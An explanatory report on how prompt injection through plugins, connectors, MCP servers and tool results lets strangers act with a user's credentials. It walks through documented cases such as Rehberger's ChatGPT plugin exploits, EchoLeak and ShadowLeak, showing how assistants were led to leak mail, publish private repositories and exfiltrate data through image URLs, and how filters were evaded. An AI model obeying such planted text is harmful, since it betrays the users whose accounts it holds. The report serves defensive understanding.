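# Risks of LLM plugins, skills and tool use for user sessions and credentials

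## How tools let injected text act with a user's authority

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are assistants built on such models. On its own, a model can draft an email but cannot send it. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are ordinary software that carries out requests the model writes, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file or clicking a button on a web page. An agent is an LLM run in a loop with tools so that it can take actions as well as answer questions.

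Many tools work on the user's own accounts, so they need proof that they act for the user, such as a token for a mailbox, a key for a payment service, or a browser already logged in to a shop. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger plants text in a message, page, file or tool result, and the language model can mistake it for an instruction. The software around the model will then use that proof to carry out the instruction in the user's name.

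### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the landlord has replied about the boiler. The assistant has one tool that searches the user's mailbox and another that sends mail.

The application sends the model the question and a list of tools, with each tool's name, a plain-language description and the arguments it accepts. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's system puts these definitions in the system message, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. The tool list is therefore part of the model's context, which is all the text the model uses to work out what to write next.

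The model then writes a tool call, a structured request containing the name of the search tool and an argument such as "landlord boiler". Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Either the developer's application or a server at the model's provider runs the operation.

The software then uses the user's authority by attaching a stored mailbox credential to its request. The mail service confirms that the credential is valid and returns the matching messages. The model does not need to see the credential, and keeping it hidden prevents the model from revealing it. But this does not limit what the model can do with the credential, because the software attaches it to every well-formed call, whatever led the model to write that call.

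Finally, the application sends the tool definitions, the original question, the model's call and the search result back to the model. The landlord's email is now in the context, word for word, beside the user's question. The model answers or writes another call, and the loop continues until it writes no more calls.

### Instructions and data in one stream

SQL injection, known since the 1990s, exploits a similar flaw in older software. An attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Developers fix this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command.

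In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that language models allow no equivalent. A model has no separate channel for commands. It receives a single sequence of text fragments and predicts the next fragment. The developer's rules, the user's question and the landlord's email differ in wording and position, and perhaps in markers that the model has learned to treat differently, but nothing in the model's design forces it to treat the email only as data. Developers train models to prioritize trusted instructions, and they also mark off outside text and run detectors over it. David C regards all of these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none.

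The weakness is hard to remove partly because it is closely tied to an ability people want. Simon Willison, the developer and blogger who named prompt injection in 2022, observes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models are useful because they follow instructions in text, but that they do not reliably follow only their user's. A user may tell an assistant to do whatever the landlord's email asks, and a model that ignored every instruction in retrieved text could not do so.

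Defences have become a good deal better at stopping these attacks. In August 2026 Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reported on a test that Anthropic had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 injection scenarios, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that the defence could catch one kind of malicious software package, which he described. His caution seems right because the test used a fixed set of scenarios in one product, and real attackers can keep changing theirs. Still, the result shows that not every planted sentence will steer every current agent.

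### Cookies, keys, tokens and scopes

A website has to recognise its user with every request. After a login, the site usually gives the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser automatically sends back with each request to that site. The session is the logged-in state that the cookie proves, and anyone who controls the browser can act within it without knowing the password. Some sites require users to verify their identity again before a payment or a password change, but the cookie is enough for most everyday actions.

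Programs that work without a browser often use an API key, a long string that a service issues to an account holder and that tends to stay valid for a long time. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) collects the setup instructions for official tool servers from Grafana, GitHub and Stripe. In all three, the user supplies a token or secret key when configuring the server, and every later call uses that credential.

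An access token, usually issued through the OAuth standard, is a more careful way to grant access. The assistant sends the user to the other service's own login page, where the user logs in and approves the link. The service then issues a string that lets the assistant's software act on the account without the password. For the links it offers, Anthropic stores these tokens and deletes them when the user disconnects the service; the user can also revoke access through the other service. Like the cookie and the key, a token generally works for anyone who has it. The security notes of Model Context Protocol (2026) therefore treat the theft of stored or logged tokens as a distinct risk.

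A token carries scopes, which list the actions and data it permits. In one example from Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a program needs permission to write files. The server refuses its request and names the missing scope, and the program can then request a token that includes it. Scopes are coarse because they specify a kind of action but not its purpose. Permission to send mail therefore allows a program to send a copy of the inbox to a thief as well as to reply to a landlord.

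Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which means that a program gets only the rights its task needs. A short history of the field by AI Engineer, a conference organiser, traces the rule to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. The rule is good advice, but it gives limited protection with assistants, because one that reads and answers mail needs the rights to read and send, and those are enough for a theft. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, raises a stricter version in which an agent receives a permission for one task and loses it straight afterwards. The brief also notes a drawback, which is that people want agents for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

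### Connectors, MCP servers, skills and plugins

Vendors sell tools under several names, and the names say little about the rights involved.

| Extension | What it adds | Whose rights it runs with |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | A link to the user's account on another service, such as mail or GitHub | The user's rights on that service, within the token's scopes |
| MCP server | A set of tools that an assistant can find and call | On the user's computer: the user's local rights plus any keys in its settings. Remote: its operator's rights on its own machine, plus whatever access the user grants |
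| Skill | A folder of written instructions, often with scripts | None of its own: the text steers tools that the agent already has, and the scripts run with the agent's rights |
| Plugin | A package that can bring new tools, instructions or code | The rights of each part it installs |

According to Anthropic's terms for personal connectors in shared team channels, Claude runs with the user's rights, so it can reach only what the user's account can reach, and it records its actions under the user's name. This limit is useful inside a company, where it keeps a junior employee's assistant out of the payroll, but it does little for the owner of a private mailbox, whose account can open everything in it. The log also attributes an action to the user even when a stranger prompted it.

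The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard through which an assistant finds and calls tools. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application that the user sees. It holds the whole conversation and enforces consent, while each server receives only what it needs and should not be able to "see into" the others. This keeps one server's operator from reading another's data directly, but a result from one server still enters the model's context and can influence the calls the model then writes to other servers. An earlier revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles, so applications have to build the consent screens and access controls. Users can also add servers that nobody has reviewed, and Anthropic warns them that Claude can perform actions in those unverified services.

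Plugins increase the risk mostly by making it easier to connect several services at once. Scripps AI Enablement's guidance on connectors mentions a Claude plugin for small businesses, launched in May 2026, that bundles links to services such as PayPal, HubSpot and Google Workspace with 15 ready-made workflows, all turned on with a single switch. Users still have to log in to the services, but they make one decision to install where they might otherwise have made several. Willison's list of products open to data theft by injection includes ChatGPT plugins as early as May 2023.

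### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy, a systems architect, described it in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, based on an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. Anyone who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the output file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

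Every check worked correctly, since the user was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the staff's licence, but it couldn't specify which to use for a given file. It was a confused deputy, a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own legitimate authority. UT Austin's lecture notes *Confused Deputy* attribute the problem to "too much ambient authority", meaning rights a program has because of where it runs or which user it runs as, without a grant for the particular act.

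Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. Refusing to write outside the user's directory would block users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing to write to anything in SYSX would block people who had legitimate access there. Refusing to write to the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to keep extending the list. (David C makes a similar objection to filters that look for known attack phrases, because an attacker can always rephrase.) Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give, and so cannot trick the compiler into writing there.

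Web browsers have a similar problem, called cross-site request forgery. A hostile page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. The browser automatically attaches the user's genuine session cookie, so the site carries out the request.

An assistant with a mailbox token is in the same position as the compiler. When an injected sentence leads it to forward a private message, the mail service checks that the token is valid, belongs to this account and permits sending. All three checks pass. They confirm whose authority the request carries, but the service cannot determine who wanted the message sent. A stronger password or a second login factor would not prevent this, because the user's login was genuine.

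The compiler had separate code for statistics and for debugging output, so a programmer could give each routine its own authority. A model lacks that separation because it processes the user's instructions and a stranger's text in a single pass. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. He also recommends a rule from Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading mail from an unknown correspondent should therefore be unable to send mail from the user's account, since the correspondent has no right to do so. The rule is sound, but it also prevents a mail assistant from doing much of what people buy it for.

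### One planted sentence, four assistants

A stranger could send an email that asks any AI assistant reading it to hand over the mailbox's contents by whatever means it has. This example makes the pessimistic assumption that the model obeys.

Without tools, the model sees only the email that the user has pasted in for a summary, and it cannot send the user's mail to the stranger who wrote the injected text. It can still produce a false summary or bad advice, which can do damage if a person acts on it. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden instructions for the screening model to approve it.

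An assistant that can read mail can search the rest of the inbox and include a contract or a medical letter in its answer. If the answer goes only to the user's screen, the worst outcome is a manipulated answer that shows the user their own private material. Whether it does must be checked in each product because, as Willison points out, an image that loads from an outside address or a link that the user clicks can carry data away in the URL. Where the application allows this, the worst outcome is a leak of everything the assistant can read, even though it has no tool for sending data.

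If an assistant can read and send email, an attacker can easily steal the user's private messages by having the assistant mail them out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes this attack on an imaginary "Email-Bot" and adds that the attacker could also have it send phishing messages to the user's friends, who would see a familiar address. By stealing password-reset links, which many services send by email, the attacker can also take over the user's other accounts.

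An assistant that can also change account settings can make the loss permanent. It can set up a rule that forwards all future mail, or lock the user out by replacing the recovery address. Revoking the assistant's token afterwards does not remove the forwarding rule. At worst, the user loses the account and whatever depends on it.

The email and the model's mistake are identical in all four cases, so attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which an agent does what the attacker wanted, is an incomplete measure of danger. A model that rarely fails but can change settings may be more dangerous than one that often fails but can only summarise. In line with this, the Frontier Model Forum recommends limits outside the model and notes that some developers offer a "logged out" mode, in which an agent works without the user's credentials.

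### Willison's three-part test

In June 2025 Willison wrote that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out (exfiltration). He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". The mail assistant that reads and sends messages meets all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server also met them because it could read public issues that anyone can file, access private repositories, and create pull requests that outsiders could see.

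The test is most useful to people who assemble their own set of tools. A vendor can fix leaks in its own product, as vendors usually have after a report, but it cannot foresee that a user will combine a web reader from one company with a mailbox connector from another. Willison recommends removing one of the three conditions, and he thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove without making the assistant much less useful.

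Willison's test leaves out harm that doesn't involve sending data to the attacker, such as when an injected instruction deletes files, places an order or changes a setting. Hardy's user likewise stole nothing from Tymshare, but the billing records were destroyed. Meta's rule, published four months after Willison's test, widens the last condition to cover any agent that can "change state or communicate externally". Meta advises that, until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session. It advises supervision for an agent that needs all three, for example with a confirmation prompt before it acts. For Email-Bot, this could mean reading mail only from trusted senders, working with no sensitive data, or sending only to trusted recipients. The restriction to trusted senders looks the weakest, because an attacker can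 take over a friend's account and a friend can unknowingly forward a message that contains an injection.

Willison liked the extension, but in *New prompt injection papers* he objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, although it can do harm even without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads public bug reports and can alter a public code repository passes both his test and Meta's, but a planted report could still lead it to damage software that other people install. Meta presents its rule as a supplement to least privilege, and under that older principle the relevant question is whether the agent needs permission to alter the repository at all.

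## ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024

In March 2023 OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT, which let the chatbot use other companies' services during a conversation. Twelve companies built the first ones, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and the automation service Zapier. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, that its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. The company promised to restrict risky behaviour and to admit users gradually. Over the next year outside researchers tested how well these measures worked.

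### How a plugin worked

To build a plugin, a developer wrote a short file called a manifest and a list of the requests the plugin's server would accept. The manifest held two descriptions of the plugin, one for people and one for the model. When a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT put the description written for the model and the list of requests into the model's context. The model used these descriptions to choose between plugins, and its calls went to the developer's server.

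Some plugins, such as the one from the travel site Kayak, needed no login. To use a plugin that worked on private mail or code, the user linked an account, usually through OAuth, which let the plugin act on that account. Each plugin ran on its developer's server, where OpenAI could not see what happened to the data.

All plugins enabled in a conversation shared one context. Someone planning a trip could therefore combine a flight plugin with a hotel plugin, but text from either could also influence calls to the other.

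### Web pages that used other plugins

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, first demonstrated this with a harmless search. In his 2023 post *ChatGPT Plugins*, he had ChatGPT read a web page containing a planted instruction. ChatGPT then used the Expedia plugin to search for flights, which the user had not asked for.

He then looked for a plugin with broader permissions and found Zapier's, which could read a user's mail, Google Drive and Slack messages. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes his test, in which the user opened a web page through WebPilot, a plugin for reading websites. Text on the page led ChatGPT to fetch the latest email through Zapier and then send the attacker a summary by requesting a web address that contained it. Willison, in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called this the first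 working demonstration he had seen of private data leaving through ChatGPT plugins.

ChatGPT had sent the mail out with a tool meant only for reading. OpenAI had limited its own browsing plugin to fetching pages and barred it from submitting forms, acknowledging that this would reduce some risks but not remove them. Such a limit can stop a planted instruction from placing an order through a web form, but it would not have stopped this theft, which needed only a page request.

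Rehberger's next case, reported in Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, was more damaging. A planted web page could use Chat with Code, a plugin that worked on the user's GitHub account, to steal private source code or make all of the user's private repositories public. A user who noticed could make the repositories private again, but that would not recover any copies strangers had made in the meantime.

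At that point the store had 445 approved plugins, and 51 of them used OAuth, which Rehberger took as a sign that they acted for the user or could reach private data. He tried a few of the 51 and found others vulnerable to the same attack. His sample was too small and informal to estimate what share of plugins were vulnerable, but it shows that Zapier and Chat with Code were not isolated cases.

### Why Rehberger compared it to forged web requests

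Rehberger called the attack cross-plugin request forgery, after cross-site request forgery in web browsers. In his example of the older attack, a web page makes the browser change the firewall settings on the user's home router. In the plugin attack, ChatGPT replaces the browser as the confused deputy, and Zapier could not distinguish its forged request from a genuine one.

The comparison explains the cause well, but the usual defense against forged web requests would not have protected Zapier. Many websites put a secret value in their own forms and refuse any request that lacks it. A hostile page on another site cannot read the value, so its forged request fails. In Zapier's case, ChatGPT itself sent the forged request and would have attached the secret along with the user's other credentials. To tell forged requests from those the user intended, Zapier needed a signal from the user that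 the model could not supply.

### OpenAI's confirmation rule

Zapier's fix required the user to confirm the action and required the confirmation to be authenticated. Rehberger thought authentication was essential because, if clicking a link in the chat were enough to confirm, planted text could make ChatGPT follow the link.

OpenAI then made user confirmation a condition of entry to the store. The criteria appear in the forum thread *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, where a developer, Dariel, asked why OpenAI had rejected a video-making plugin. Another member replied with a list of rules that might apply. These included requirements to enforce "user confirmation before taking an action", with Zapier as the example, and to use OAuth if the plugin acted in the world.

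Rehberger welcomed the rule but objected that OpenAI did not seem to be enforcing it. Chat with Code was in the store even though a web page could still make it publish private repositories. OpenAI's reviewers did reject plugins, as Dariel found. But a reviewer can recognise a video generator from its description, while finding a missing confirmation probably requires linking a test account and trying each action.

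The rule also left every developer to build the same safeguard separately. Rehberger wanted OpenAI to solve the problem once, inside ChatGPT. He had written to the company at least four times with little result, and had contacted developers directly, some of whom never answered. In June 2023, OpenAI gave developers a general way to connect its models to tools and again left the safeguards to them. *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*, a forum post about that release, quotes the company's acknowledgement that "untrusted data from a tool's output can instruct the model" to take unintended actions, and reports OpenAI's advice to add confirmation steps.

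ChatGPT gained its own confirmation step with GPTs, the customised chatbots that replaced plugins. A GPT's developer could mark an action as consequential, and ChatGPT would ask the user before running it. In Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, from 2024, Rehberger accepted this as a mitigation that put the user in control, though he thought the dialog did not show clearly what the action was about to do. He also wanted ChatGPT to track which text came from outside and to stop calling powerful tools automatically once a conversation contained any. Marking actions in advance cannot do this, because the developer does not know what else the conversation will contain.

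### The Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner framework

Rehberger's attacker was an outsider who controlled text on a web page. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner considered a wider set of attackers. They treated the user, the plugin (with its developer) and the platform (ChatGPT and OpenAI) as three separate parties, trusted none of them, and assumed that an outsider could take over any of them. For each pair, they listed what one party might want to do to the other and how it could do so, drawing partly on earlier research into phones, websites and smart homes.

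They then compared their list of attacks with the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023. They read the manifests and request lists, tried out the plugins that looked suspicious, and revised the list as they went. The table gives the main goals that they found plugins capable of achieving.

| Parties | What the attacker wants | Plugins capable of it |
|---|---|---|
| Plugin and user | Manipulate the user | 37 |
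| Plugin and user | Collect the user's data | 35 |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's account on another service | 27 |
| Plugin and user | Take over the user's computer or server | 2 |
| Plugin and platform | Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Plugin and plugin | Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |

These numbers measure what plugins were capable of, not actual abuse. The researchers carried out no attacks, and they note that bugs or careless design could explain what they saw. The framework also covers attacks by the platform, such as OpenAI diverting a plugin's customers to its own services, but the researchers had no examples of most of these.

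ChatSSHPlug, a plugin for managing remote servers, asked users to enter their password or private key in the chat. The researchers entered a password, and later in the same conversation asked another plugin, PDF Exporter, to turn the chat into a PDF. PDF Exporter's server received the whole conversation, including the password, although its privacy policy stated that it collected no personal information. The password leaked because it was in a context that several companies' software shared, and the leak required neither an injection nor a dishonest developer.

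The description of AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write Amazon product listings, included an instruction to always reply in English. When the plugin was enabled, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session, even if the user wrote in another language and never used the plugin. The effect was trivial, but a malicious developer could have put a more harmful instruction in the description. In another test, the researchers asked for shoes from Amazon and told ChatGPT not to use any third-party service. ChatGPT still sent the request to Lexi Shopper, a third-party plugin with the word "Amazon" in its description.

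OpenAI decided that the issues the researchers reported posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers replied that users and plugins were also at risk. OpenAI's answer may be defensible if "the platform" means its own servers, since none of these plugins broke into them, but the user would have suffered any harm from the password that reached PDF Exporter. One plugin company told the researchers that it had already reported its problem to OpenAI, the only party able to fix it, and that OpenAI had not fixed it.

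Iqbal and colleagues recommended that platforms host the plugins' code, so that reviewers can inspect every update, and control access through permissions, as phones do. They also suggested running each plugin in its own sandbox, with a defined channel for passing data between plugins. Under that design, PDF Exporter would not have received the server password by default. But plugins were supposed to work together, and each barrier between them makes that harder. The researchers regarded this as an open design problem.

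### Flaws in the account-linking process

Some attacks on plugins needed no planted text because they exploited flaws in how users linked their accounts. After an OAuth login, the other service sends the browser back with a short-lived code, which the assistant's software exchanges for an access token. This is safe only if the software ensures that the same person started the process and logged in, and that the code goes back to the right program.

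Salt Security (2024), which sells API security, described three security flaws in ChatGPT's plugin system. One, in ChatGPT itself, let an attacker send a victim a link containing an approval code for the attacker's own plugin. SecurityWeek reported that ChatGPT would then install the plugin without the victim's confirmation. After that, anything the victim typed could reach the attacker.

PluginLab, a framework for building plugins, also had a flaw. It did not properly check who was requesting a code, so an attacker could obtain one in another user's name. This exposed the repositories of people who used AskTheCode, a plugin that connected ChatGPT to GitHub, and SC Media noted that the victim did not have to click on anything. Several other plugins did not check the address to which the code was sent, so a doctored link could deliver it to an attacker. Salt Security said that OpenAI and the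 developers fixed all of these flaws quickly and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them.

Similar mistakes reappeared in the platforms companies use to build agents. In *Back to the Future*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Luo, Wang and colleagues traced them to a change in who manages the tokens. Many small developers would rather not handle OAuth, so platforms offer a token manager that runs the login, stores the token and gives the agent only a reference to it. This spares developers a task they often get wrong. But the OAuth standard does not cover this arrangement, so each vendor invented its own way to connect the agent, which holds the user's identity, to the token manager, which receives the authorization code.

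The researchers found 16 vulnerable cases of four kinds:

- In five, an attacker could start linking an account and have the victim finish, so that the victim's account ended up attached to the attacker's session. The platform should check that the same user did both.
- Two, both at Microsoft, came from a faulty version of that check. It sent the browser to one further address, and an attacker could influence which. The token manager should accept only an exact, pre-approved address.
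- In three, the token manager used a single registration for many agents, so a user's consent to one agent also counted as consent to an attacker's. Each agent needs a registration of its own.
- In six, a malicious agent could receive a login code meant for another agent. Each tool in each agent needs its own return address.

One of the last six was in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents. If a victim clicked one link, an attacker could log in to a company's private assistant under the victim's name and access the assistant's data and tools. Microsoft fixed the flaw. By the time of the talk, vendors had fixed about half of the 16. The researchers also found the first kind of flaw in a draft proposal for MCP. Arcade, the company behind the proposal, revised it after they reported the flaw.

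These login flaws would have been just as serious if the model had ignored every planted instruction, because the model takes no part in the login exchange. Unlike prompt injection, they have definite fixes. The fixes are harder to apply to agents that people use inside Slack or Telegram, because a login page cannot easily send the browser back to a particular chat. For those agents, Microsoft has the user copy a PIN into the conversation.

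### How the store closed

OpenAI began to retire plugins well before Salt Security published its findings. At its developer conference on 6 November 2023, it removed them from ChatGPT's home screen, as Gizmodo reported, and encouraged developers to move to GPTs. From 19 March 2024, users could no longer install new plugins or start new conversations with existing ones, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's forum. Existing plugin conversations ended on 9 April.

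In the announcement that KnowTechie quoted, OpenAI cited the adoption of GPTs by users and builders, not security, as its reason for retiring plugins. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that plugins lacked "product market fit". The change did not remove the underlying risk, because GPTs could also connect to outside services, and Salt Security warned that they posed similar dangers.

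### OWASP's advice and OpenAI's current rules

OpenAI has since revived the name "plugins" for packages that can combine skills, MCP servers and a visual interface. ChatGPT shares a directory of them with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Much of what OpenAI now tells developers was already in *LLM07*, a 2023 entry on insecure plugin design from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software flaws. OWASP warned against plugins that treat everything the model sends as if the user had written it, the mistake behind Rehberger's demonstrations. In one of the entry's scenarios, an attacker uses injected text and a poorly protected code plugin to transfer ownership of the user's repositories and lock the user out.

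OWASP advised developers to accept narrow, checked inputs instead of free text, to follow least privilege, and to require manual confirmation of any action by a sensitive plugin. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* similarly advises developers to request only the scopes they need, assume that prompt injection will reach their server, check the scopes on every tool call, and require human confirmation for irreversible operations.

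The largest change since 2023 is that developers are now supposed to use ChatGPT's confirmation prompts, instead of having to build their own dialog into each plugin. These prompts depend on what each tool does, so OpenAI's *Plugins* requires developers to label tools that only read, tools that can destroy something and tools that deal with outside systems. A tool that sends data out, for example by email or upload, counts as one that writes, so that ChatGPT can ask the user first. OpenAI lists wrong or missing labels as a common cause of rejection.

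Other rules cover the cases that Iqbal and colleagues found. Developers are not allowed to write descriptions that steer the model towards their plugin and away from others, request the full conversation "just in case", or collect passwords and keys. If enforced, these rules would have caused problems for Lexi Shopper, PDF Exporter and ChatSSHPlug.

Enforcement still depends heavily on what developers declare about their own tools. A label that was accurate at review can become wrong later because, according to OpenAI's submission guide, changes to a plugin's MCP server go live after only automated checks. OpenAI also suggests putting warnings such as "Do not use to delete records" in tool descriptions. These may prevent honest mistakes, but they enter the same context as an attacker's text, and the model may not follow them. OpenAI also asks for checks on the server, which do not depend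 on whether the model follows a warning.

The labels are least clear for a tool like WebPilot. It fits OpenAI's definition of a read-only tool because it only retrieves pages, yet it sent the email summary to the attacker in 2023. Developers would also have to label it as dealing with outside systems, but the guidelines let ChatGPT decide whether that label results in a question to the user.

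## EchoLeak: a mail assistant that only reads

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant for office workers. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats, and a language model writes an answer from the results. Only the organisation's own staff can use it. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that let a stranger steal this material by sending an employee one email. Copilot could not send mail on its own, and the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

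### Discovery, severity and known use

Aim's researchers found the flaw and told Microsoft about it in January 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). *EchoLeak*, a case study by Reddy and Gujral (2025), dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw's official entry, CVE-2025-32711, appeared on 11 June.

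GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, has a copy of that entry with two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 (critical) from Microsoft and 7.5 (high) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both scores assume that the attacker needs no account and no help from the user. Microsoft scored the flaw higher because it counted the damage as spreading beyond the faulty component and included a small risk that the attacker could alter data.

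Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, but it made that entry only three days after the disclosure.

Copilot had leaked mail in a similar way before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a planted email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the user to click the link for the data to leave.

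### How an answer on the screen sent data out

Like Rehberger's WebPilot demonstration, EchoLeak sent data out inside a web address, in this case the address of a picture. A browser that loads a picture sends the full address to the server, and servers commonly log these addresses, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. If the address contains a line from a contract, the server's owner can read that line in the log, even if the picture does not exist.

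Aim's account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), shows how a stranger's email could produce such an address. The email first had to get into the material that Copilot searched. It arrived in the mailbox like any other message, and the researchers wrote it to match questions on many everyday office topics. Microsoft used a classifier, a program trained to recognise prompt injection, to keep such messages away from the model. The classifier missed this email because it read like a request to the human recipient.

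When the employee later asked Copilot about one of those topics, the search returned the email along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive details from the rest of its context. Access controls did not prevent this because the employee was allowed to see every document involved. Ravia calls this step an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation directs the model to data from inside it. Copilot was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

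The model then put the details into the address of an image in its answer. Copilot had a filter to remove external links and images, but it recognised only some of the ways to write them.

The last safeguard was the content security policy on Copilot's page, which limited the sites from which the browser could load images. The policy did not allow the attacker's server, but it did allow a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted that service, which then contacted the attacker's server.

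Copilot normally lists the documents it used for an answer, which might have drawn attention to the strange email. The researchers found that an instruction in the email could stop Copilot from mentioning it. Reddy and Gujral note that the user would have seen at most what looked like a broken image or link.

### Why no confirmation prompt appeared

Microsoft requires users to confirm some of Copilot's actions. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the user must approve the text and send it (Microsoft, 2025). EchoLeak never reached such a step, because searching the mailbox and showing the answer counted only as reading and displaying. The browser then loaded the image as it would on any web page.

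EchoLeak therefore met all three conditions of Willison's test, although Copilot had no tool for sending mail. A developer who judged the risk only from a list of Copilot's tools would have missed that data could leave through the software that displayed the answer.

A later Microsoft product, Copilot Cowork, had a related problem. Willison reported in May 2026, in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, that its agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Although only the user received these messages, they could contain external images, and opening a message could send data to an attacker. The data could include download links that gave access to the user's files without a login.

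Asking the user before loading each image would be a poor remedy. OpenAI warns that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

### ShadowLeak and the provider's servers

The security company Radware found a leak that did not involve the user's browser. Its report, *ShadowLeak*, concerns Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading websites and linked accounts before it writes a report. The researchers linked it to a Gmail account containing a planted email and asked it to study that day's messages. Deep Research found an employee's name and address in another message, then opened a URL containing those details, which sent them to the researchers' server.

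At first, the model refused a direct request and several disguised ones, and it sometimes searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. Radware kept revising the email until the attack worked every time in repeated tests. This success rate applies to a carefully tuned email and one version of the product, so it does not show how often an ordinary injection would have worked. But an attacker could have tuned an email the same way on their own account before sending it to a victim.

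Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which compares the two cases, notes that ShadowLeak was not evidence of a campaign against real victims.

A company would have found ShadowLeak much harder to detect than EchoLeak. In EchoLeak, the employee's browser made the first request. A company that closely inspected its web traffic, including traffic to services it trusted, could in principle have noticed an odd request to Teams. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request, so it never passed through the company's web filter or the monitoring software on the employee's laptop, and nothing appeared on the screen. The company could still look for the planted email when it arrived, but it would have needed records from OpenAI to see the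 leak itself. The lack of known victims is therefore weaker evidence that no one was attacked than it would be if companies could observe the leak.

Radware suggests stripping hidden text from mail before an agent reads it. This takes little effort, but it cannot catch a visible instruction that looks like normal business. The company prefers continuously monitoring whether an agent's actions still match what the user asked for, and it sells this kind of protection.

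### The fixes and what they cost

One way to stop an attack like EchoLeak is to keep outside mail away from internal documents. Reddy and Gujral propose that an assistant answer from internal sources by default and include outside messages only when the user asks for them. This is a serious drawback for an office assistant, because much office work involves comparing the two, such as checking a supplier's offer against a budget. Aim's statements conflict on whether customers already had this option. Ravia wrote that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack, but Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside email. It also says the default configuration left customers exposed.

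Microsoft also has a milder version, Spotlighting, which leaves outside text in the context but marks or transforms it and tells the model not to follow instructions in it. The assistant keeps all its sources, but some forms of marking can make the assistant worse at the task. Microsoft classes Spotlighting as a probabilistic defence, meaning that it makes attacks less likely to succeed but cannot rule them out.

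Restrictions on links and images can be firmer because ordinary software enforces them, whatever the model writes. After Rehberger reported an image leak, Microsoft blocked that route and took similar steps against certain untrusted links. Amazon dealt with a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by making links unclickable. With these restrictions, users lose images or have to copy an address by hand to check a source.

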